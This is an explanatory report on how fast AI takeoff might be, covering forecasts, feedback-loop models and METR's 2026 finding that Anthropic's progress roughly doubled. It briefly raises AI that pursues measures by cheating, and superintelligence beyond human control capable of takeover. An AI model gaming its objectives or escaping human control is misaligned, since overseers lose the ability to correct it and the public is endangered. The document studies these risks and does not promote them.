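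The same thing can happen inside the technology. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. As that algorithm improves, it accounts for less of the total cost, and progress stalls at the limit set by the other one. Some algorithms are also close to their own limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

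They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become extremely good at improving whatever a benchmark measures, and at other work that is easy to check, without becoming equally good at messier work. Takeoff would then be fast in software and mathematics and slow in most of the economy.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research itself has many results that are easy to check. A model's error in predicting text it has not seen is a precise measure of progress in the first stage of training. Researchers could also measure how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or test whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Better learning methods also tend to work outside the field that produced them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language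 models, to improve machine translation, and it also works well for generating images.

Cindy Wu objects that Patel's argument skips the hardest part, which is turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can pursue without cheating. She thinks this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel's examples show that such measures exist, but not that they cover everything a researcher has to judge. The transformer is better evidence for him and for Yudkowsky, because it was a single idea that improved many abilities.

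Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, describes the usual argument that these gaps won't last: once an AI is even slightly better than every human at AI research, developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But he questions whether today's methods can be improved far enough. If the best possible version of the current recipe is not much better than the present one, the copies will quickly reach it and stop making progress.

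### Real-world data

Some of the data that AI systems learn from comes only from events outside the computer. A model trained in simulated offices may do badly in real ones, a problem researchers call the sim-to-real gap. Beren Millidge, the technology chief of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel that this gap would be his default explanation if AI had still not transformed the world by 2036. AI would be excellent at everything people had turned into a benchmark or training exercise, but something would still go wrong in practice. He thinks this outcome is unlikely because models already apply some of what they learn in training to new situations.

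Millidge has also argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, a million AI researchers inventing new architectures might be working on the less important part of the problem. Patel accepts much of this. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than model design did. This supports Hanson's view that a large stock of content matters more than clever design.

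Patel replies that most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from synthetic (computer-generated) text. Machine-learning researchers did that work without being experts in anything else, so AI systems could probably do it too. This answers only part of the objection, because the study looked at public collections of text, which contain few records of how a hospital or a factory deals with an unusual problem. Cunningham and colleagues add that filtering looks like a one-time gain, though AI may be able to automate more of the data for later stages of training.

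### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close the loop is to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers, more computing power for training or any other outside input. This depends on the product of three numbers: how much software improves for a given increase in research, how much capability rises as software improves, and how much more research gets done as capability rises. If the product is above 1, each turn of the loop increases research by more than the last.

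For the first number they use 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and get about 6.5. The third number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means every extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

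No one has measured the third number directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from what Anthropic's staff report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that using Claude made them about four times as fast. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required a speed-up of around tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. Their estimate dates from September 2026, so it doesn't draw on the November report from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

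The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they note, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Labour is also only one part of research, so making staff four times faster does not make research four times faster. Both corrections would lower the 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, so if the gain per point has been rising, as they think, the latest models may be well above it.

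The 15% threshold is uncertain because it is based on software efficiency tripling each year, while the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list for recent language models range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold. All else equal, tenfold progress would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. Progress of 2.5-fold would raise the threshold to about 18%. Their judgement that the loop falls short of sustaining itself is reasonable for the middle of that range, but not for all of it.

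Crossing the threshold would not determine how long takeoff lasts, because all three numbers can change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a model in which a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and can later stop being self-amplifying as research gets harder. Ord similarly concludes from the mathematics that measurements over a limited period can make an explosion seem more or less likely, but cannot confirm it or rule it out without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

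Companies could narrow the range by publishing data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much of its research budget any company spends on running AI researchers, although OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

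## How long do forecasters expect takeoff to last?

Few people have published an estimate of how long takeoff will last. Many more have forecast when some kind of AI will arrive, which is a separate question. Others estimate how much faster than usual AI will improve, but converting that into a duration requires an assumption about how much improvement separates the two thresholds that mark the start and end of takeoff.

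### The survey of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 549 people directly about the duration of takeoff, and 170 replied. They told respondents to assume that at some point an AI would exist that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents then gave the probability that some machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years. The percentages below are medians.

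| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

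Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. That is true of the whole sample, but more than two-fifths of the replies came from people who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI. The typical respondent among the most-cited authors thought the transition was as likely to take more than 30 years as less. Because the survey asked for probabilities at only two time points, we can't tell whether the typical respondent in the whole sample thought the chance of superintelligence would reach 50% nearer five years or 25 years after human-level AI.

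The survey also shows that forecasters can roughly agree on when human-level AI will arrive but disagree about how long takeoff will last. The four groups' median estimates of the year by which human-level AI was as likely as not fell between 2040 and 2050, but the probabilities they gave for superintelligence within 30 years after that ranged from 50% to 90%.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson used a model instead of a poll in his report for Open Philanthropy, the source of the 20% and 100% thresholds mentioned earlier. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, he ranks AI systems by "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. He then estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every cognitive task than one that can do 20% of them.

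Davidson estimates that human-level AI would take one to nine orders of magnitude more training computation than AI that could do 20% of jobs, and he thinks a gap of about four is most likely. The upper end comes from a rough estimate that human-level AI needs about 10^35 operations of training, while GPT-4 took about 10^24 and was still far from being able to do 20% of jobs. The lower end comes from comparing less able and more able humans, who differ by under one order of magnitude, judging by brain size. Perhaps the less able could do 20% of jobs.

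Davidson expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for a while, which would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in four years. But he expected growth to speed up toward the end, as AI becomes more useful, attracts more investment and does more of the research itself. His central estimate is about three years from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

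He separately estimates that going from AGI to superintelligence would take 1 to 12 months. He argues that AGI would make software research more than ten times faster, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If improvements did not get harder to find, efficiency at ten times that pace would double ten times in a year, a thousandfold gain.

A worked example quoted by Astral Codex Ten shows how takeoff could be fast. It assumes that the next doubling of software efficiency needs four million researcher-years. A company that had just trained an AGI could run 100 million copies on a tenth of its training hardware. The doubling would then take about two weeks, which the example rounds to about a month. Both figures assume that the copies can work in parallel without waiting for each other or for chips.

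Davidson's full model allows for bottlenecks. It has sixteen main parameters and about fifty minor ones, and he ran it many times with values drawn at random from his ranges. Astral Codex Ten found it hard to prevent an explosion by changing one setting at a time, except by making research very hard to do in parallel or bottlenecks very severe. Switching all the settings to the "conservative" preset prevented it. The three-year estimate therefore depends on Davidson's combined guesses about several uncertain quantities and doesn't follow from economics alone.

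The model's median date for human-level AI was 2043, later than most of the forecasts below. That doesn't refute its estimate of how long takeoff will last, but the two estimates share many inputs. If AGI needs much less compute than Davidson assumed, it will arrive sooner, and the gap AI must cross during takeoff may be smaller too.

### How many years of progress in one?

By 2025 Davidson was forecasting how much AI progress would be compressed into a given period, instead of how long takeoff would last. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he and Houlden estimate that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress means the gain made in a year at recent rates, from better software and more computing power combined.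 The forecast requires software alone to produce that gain, so growth in the supply of chips would add to it.

To turn Davidson and Houlden's two estimates into a takeoff time, one has to guess how many years of progress, at the ordinary pace, separate the first fully automated research from superintelligence. If the gap is five years, the chance of closing it within a year is between 20% and 60%, and if it is fifteen, the chance is below 20%. People who accept both estimates could therefore still disagree about whether takeoff will last months or years.

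In a 2025 paper for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a century of progress in a decade, a tenfold acceleration across technology in general. They treat the explosion in AI's own abilities separately from the technological and industrial explosions that could follow, so their tenfold figure is closer to Cotra's measure of physical technology than to an estimate of the time from AGI to superintelligence.

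Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which suggests that automation could make progress two to 20 times faster. Five years of progress at the usual rate would then take between three months and two and a half years.

METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute to find out why forecasters disagree so much. The participants were eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They imagined several possible results from tests of AI systems, and for each one estimated the probability of rapid acceleration from automated AI research and of large effects on society. This design separates disagreement about what the test results will be from disagreement about what they would imply, which an ordinary survey mixes together. Eighteen people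 are too few to represent expert opinion, but enough to try out the questions.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often than anyone else discussed here, mostly by changing the dates. Its December 2025 update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, predicts when AI will pass a series of milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous one, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

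The forecast dates then moved closer again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their medians for TED-AI, which matches top experts at nearly all mental work, became about a year and a half earlier.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecast dates only slightly in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they added a forecasting method. They had relied on METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. But nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. The new method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that zero means AI gives no help, and estimate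 how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today and twice as fast in six months, the remainder doubles from 0.5 to 1. At that rate, programmers would be three times as fast after another six months and five times as fast six months after that.

Three months later the group revised its views much more. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in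 2027*.

The update reports that all its authors now think an SAR, an AI that can take over AI research from people, will probably arrive in 2027. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Mowshowitz reports that Lifland's median for SAR had been about 2030.

They reached the SAR date in several ways:

| What they extrapolate or assume | When an SAR arrives |
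|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing research speed-up from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
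| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but several depend on data from one company or on METR's interpretation of it, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. The company's staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. The earliest date comes from the model that had just failed to predict the speed-up. Keeping only the runs that match the new estimate makes the model fit, but doesn't correct whatever was wrong with it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

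However, the first three rows leave out any further acceleration from automation. If METR is right about the recent pace, that pace only has to continue for an SAR to arrive in late 2027 or 2028, without an intelligence explosion.

The two headline forecasts imply something about how long takeoff would last, although none of these dates is itself a takeoff time. Suppose a forecaster gave 70% to an SAR in 2027 and 50% to TED-AI by the end of that year. If the SAR did arrive in 2027, TED-AI would have about a five-in-seven chance of following by the end of the year. That suggests a gap of months rather than years. The exact length depends on when in 2027 the SAR arrives, because the time left in the year ranges from eleven months for a system finished in January to one month for a system finished in November.

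### Christiano in 2018 and 2026

Paul Christiano, who proposed the test based on doublings of world output, was for years the best-known defender of the view that takeoff would be gradual. In 2018 he expected takeoff to be slow by that test, and he expected AI to transform the economy before the most extreme growth began.

In the gradual view, as Astral Codex Ten explains it, an AI that does 1% of AI research slightly speeds up the development of the next system, which does a larger share and speeds up progress further. The rival school, centred on Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a more sudden takeoff. It argued that a new kind of AI might far surpass its predecessors, just as humans reached the moon and chimpanzees, whose brains are rather similar, did not. For any given date of human-level AI, the gradual view implies larger effects before that date, because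 the weaker systems already matter.

In a November 2026 interview, Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026). He meant systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. Patel's summary describes them as powerful enough to overthrow the government.

Christiano now says that his most obvious forecasting error was expecting much slower progress, and that this was already true a year earlier (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He says his view changed further in the previous two months because of METR's report on Anthropic and AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science.

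BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the board member's claim that AI helped produce more mathematical advances in October than in the previous decade. He worries that machine learning might speed up similarly. He grants that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for its experiments, but companies are also putting much more money and effort into automating it than into automating mathematics.

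Christiano's account of how takeoff would happen has changed much less. He still expects AI to automate its own development gradually, with each gain increasing the quantity and quality of research labour. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

That future could be either fast or slow by Christiano's 2018 definition. If superintelligence arrived in November 2027, world output would not yet have doubled over any recent four-year period. The takeoff would be fast if output then doubled within a year. But if factories and power stations took several years to catch up, a four-year doubling could still come first. So the one-in-three forecast doesn't by itself show that Christiano has abandoned slow takeoff as he defined it.

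His forecast also doesn't say how long takeoff will last, because he gives no start date, and it doesn't come from a model. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can supply a probability for the related risk of an AI takeover, so any number is somebody's subjective opinion. His forecast deserves attention mainly because he used to expect slower progress and can explain what changed his mind.

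### Erdil and the slower forecasters

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, finds the same evidence less convincing. He discusses it with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel says Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil himself says 10–20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo's figure is above 50%.

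The forecasters disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil gives the example of ten years of progress in six months. He claims the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in this scenario, though he doesn't claim it is impossible.

Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot. AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn the same thing, would then disappear fairly quickly because much more research would go into fixing them. Erdil doubts this last step, where a shortage of chips or real-world data would matter most.

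Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which does not determine how long takeoff will last. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and AI-controlled robots that can fold laundry at about human speed.

Other forecasts also give arrival dates. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives much later dates. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047. The respondents answered months before METR's report on Anthropic,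 so their dates don't take it into account.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, rejects the newer forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that tests with clear right and wrong answers exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary research. He says OpenAI's records of its own work show that the length of tasks AI completes reliably is growing far more slowly than the fast forecasts require.

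The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas object for a different reason. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely but still possible.

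### Definitions, models and judgement

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different milestones. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 and full automation in 2040 are thirteen years apart, but an SAR only has to excel at AI research, while full automation requires AI to do everybody's job. When asked the same question, whether AI will be better than any human expert before 2029, Erdil puts the chance at roughly one in five and Kokotajlo at more than one in two. That is still a large difference, but both think it is small enough that the world needs a plan in either case.

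The forecasts of the experts surveyed in June are harder to reconcile with those of the AI Futures Project. The survey's definition of AGI requires outperforming 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a higher bar than the one for an SAR. Even so, someone could expect an SAR in 2027 and AGI in 2050 only if they believed that automated AI research could run for 23 years without producing AGI. Definitions can explain a few years of this gap, and most of the rest must be a real disagreement about AI.

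A forecaster's choice of model matters most when forecasting how long takeoff will last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Erdil and Kokotajlo both gave an 80% chance that AI will fully automate AI research before 2029. If Kokotajlo gave a 65% chance that an explosion would then follow by the deadline, and Erdil gave 20%, their overall forecasts would be 52% and 16%, close to their actual ones. A disagreement about the feedback loop alone could therefore produce the whole difference. This is the same dispute as the one about *r* and the value of extra experiments, and nobody has the data to settle it.

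Forecasters disagree even when they share a model. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had worked together for years, used the same model but gave medians for full coding automation two years apart. In November their group's probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Those differences come from judgements about what to put into the model and how far to trust the answer. Mowshowitz points out that with exponential growth, a small change in the assumed acceleration can change the dates a lot.

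A good record of predicting benchmark scores is little help in choosing between takeoff forecasts, because forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about what follows from them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted AI's 2025 test scores about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

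## How fast are capability gains arriving now?

The November forecasts changed because of measurements made at Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and what might stop it. METR published its findings a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

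Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys and data on code output. METR also interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded.

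Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They would not have predicted a clear speed-up, because improvements tend to get harder to find and Anthropic already depended on growing computing power, so going faster would have required remarkable growth in something else.

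### Measuring the speed-up

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Indexes like these exist because a benchmark can no longer separate models once they get nearly everything right, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones.

Epoch AI gets round this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. If a model has ability C, and a benchmark has difficulty D and steepness α, the expected score is

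1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch looks for the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. Neighbouring generations of models are tested on some of the same benchmarks, so the index can put GPT-4 and a model from 2026 on one scale even if they have no test in common.

METR calculates that Anthropic's AECI scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

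The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the scale. Test results show which tasks are harder, but they don't establish how much harder. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards. If a point near the top of the scale represented half as much improvement as a point in the middle, the acceleration would disappear. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

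The baseline is another weak point. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

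A single large jump could also look like a faster trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's jump in the spring with Claude Mythos Preview. Leaks suggested that the model belonged to a new, larger class. If its gains came from an unusual amount of computing power, later models might return to a slower pace. Mowshowitz concedes that anyone who looked only at released models could still believe this in the autumn.

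The unreleased models make a one-off jump a less likely explanation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies the model) had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. After a one-off jump, the estimate should have fallen as later models were added, but it rose.

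Outside Anthropic, the change is much smaller. Epoch AI's index of the best public models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year, which is slightly above the trend but far from double. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic was catching up, since a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier without moving it. The public index also omits the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate. Even so, Anthropic's figure does not show that AI as a whole is now advancing twice as fast.

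Revenue, by contrast, can overstate an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- to fourfold, came to make up more of the total.

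### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but that growth did not speed up. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and everything else contributes about 0.2.

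That 80% is a subjective judgement, and most of the reasoning behind it is not public. Other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises the argument that a hiring spree, a lot of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these explains why it has lasted. Anthropic's employees disagree, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

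Another said that trying out an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so researchers skipped some experiments, and that with AI they now test far more ideas. Staff told METR that people still direct the research and AI mostly assists, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

The largest reported gains are also the least reliable. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model increased their productivity, and the average answer was about 12 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and faster staff don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

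METR has reason to distrust workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers the following spring, they reported a median 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave lower estimates than any other group.

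Counting code avoids asking people how productive they feel, but it has problems too. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. His argument assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, which would be false if models write long-winded code. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

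The third question, what might stop the acceleration, matters most for takeoff. METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and found no evidence of one that would prevent further progress within twelve months. It was not confident about this. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic withheld some data that it considered too sensitive. Even if METR is right, a limit could still appear after those twelve months, such as a chip shortage in 2028.

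### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's published estimates rose through 2026, but they lagged behind what it knew. In February it released a risk report on models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a section on the danger from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

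Mythos Preview came with a claim that AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls that very unlikely.

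By then Anthropic had set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to monitor its internal AI development more closely and make its models harder to steal. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, placed its models below the threshold because AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less sure of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, with better models no longer scoring noticeably higher.

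METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

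METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further after reading its November assessment and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration".

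Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold of doubling the rate of progress depends partly on whether all progress counts or only the part due to AI. If total progress is running at 1.9 or 2 times the old rate, Anthropic is at or very near the threshold. If only AI's contribution counts, applying METR's 80% share to the increase lowers the figure to 1.7 or 1.8. These differences are much smaller than the measurement uncertainty, so a threshold of exactly two is hard to apply.

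Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Helping other companies go faster is a real drawback of publishing, and it would worsen the problem METR worries about. Still, METR had written about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so people outside the company have to take much of the conclusion on METR's word, which METR says is not ideal.

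The delay also matters more when progress is fast. The August report covers models up to 15 July, and METR published its review of it on 5 November. At twice the old pace, models improve as much in those 16 weeks as they used to in more than seven months.

### Time horizons

METR's better-known measure is the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. To build it, METR timed skilled people on a wide range of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original collection, which ranged from 66 software steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research-engineering problems that experts had eight hours to work on. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%.

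METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At the higher success rate, it was about level with older models, so someone who needs reliable work would have seen far less progress than the 50% figure suggested. That figure also does not mean that the model works, or can replace a person, for nearly five hours.

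METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found a much faster recent trend. *METR Time Horizons* puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months, but describes this pace as probably temporary. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets, spending on it can't keep growing much faster than those budgets.

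It is now hard to tell whether that slowdown has happened. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model starts failing half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a model solves nearly every task, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data, and one or two lucky successes can change the estimate substantially. The problem had already appeared with Opus 4.5, whose estimate had an upper limit of over 20 hours, probably because of noise.

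Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR would have to pay for four weeks of skilled work to time one person on a 160-hour task, and one person isn't enough to show how long the task usually takes. If horizons double every four months, new tasks twice as long as the old ones would extend the measurements by only four months.

### Smooth index, sudden scores

A steadily rising index seems to support the view that AI passes through intermediate levels, but scores on a single benchmark can jump within months. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up for comparing models.

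Both records can be accurate because the index formula uses an S-shaped curve. The same improvement in ability barely changes a model's score when its ability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, but changes it a lot near the middle of the curve. The table below converts three ARC-AGI-3 scores back into positions on the curve, given as values of α(C − D), where zero corresponds to a score of 50%.

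| Date in 2026 | Best score | Position on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 24 July (Claude Opus 5) | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September (GPT-6 Astra) | 62.7% | +0.5 |

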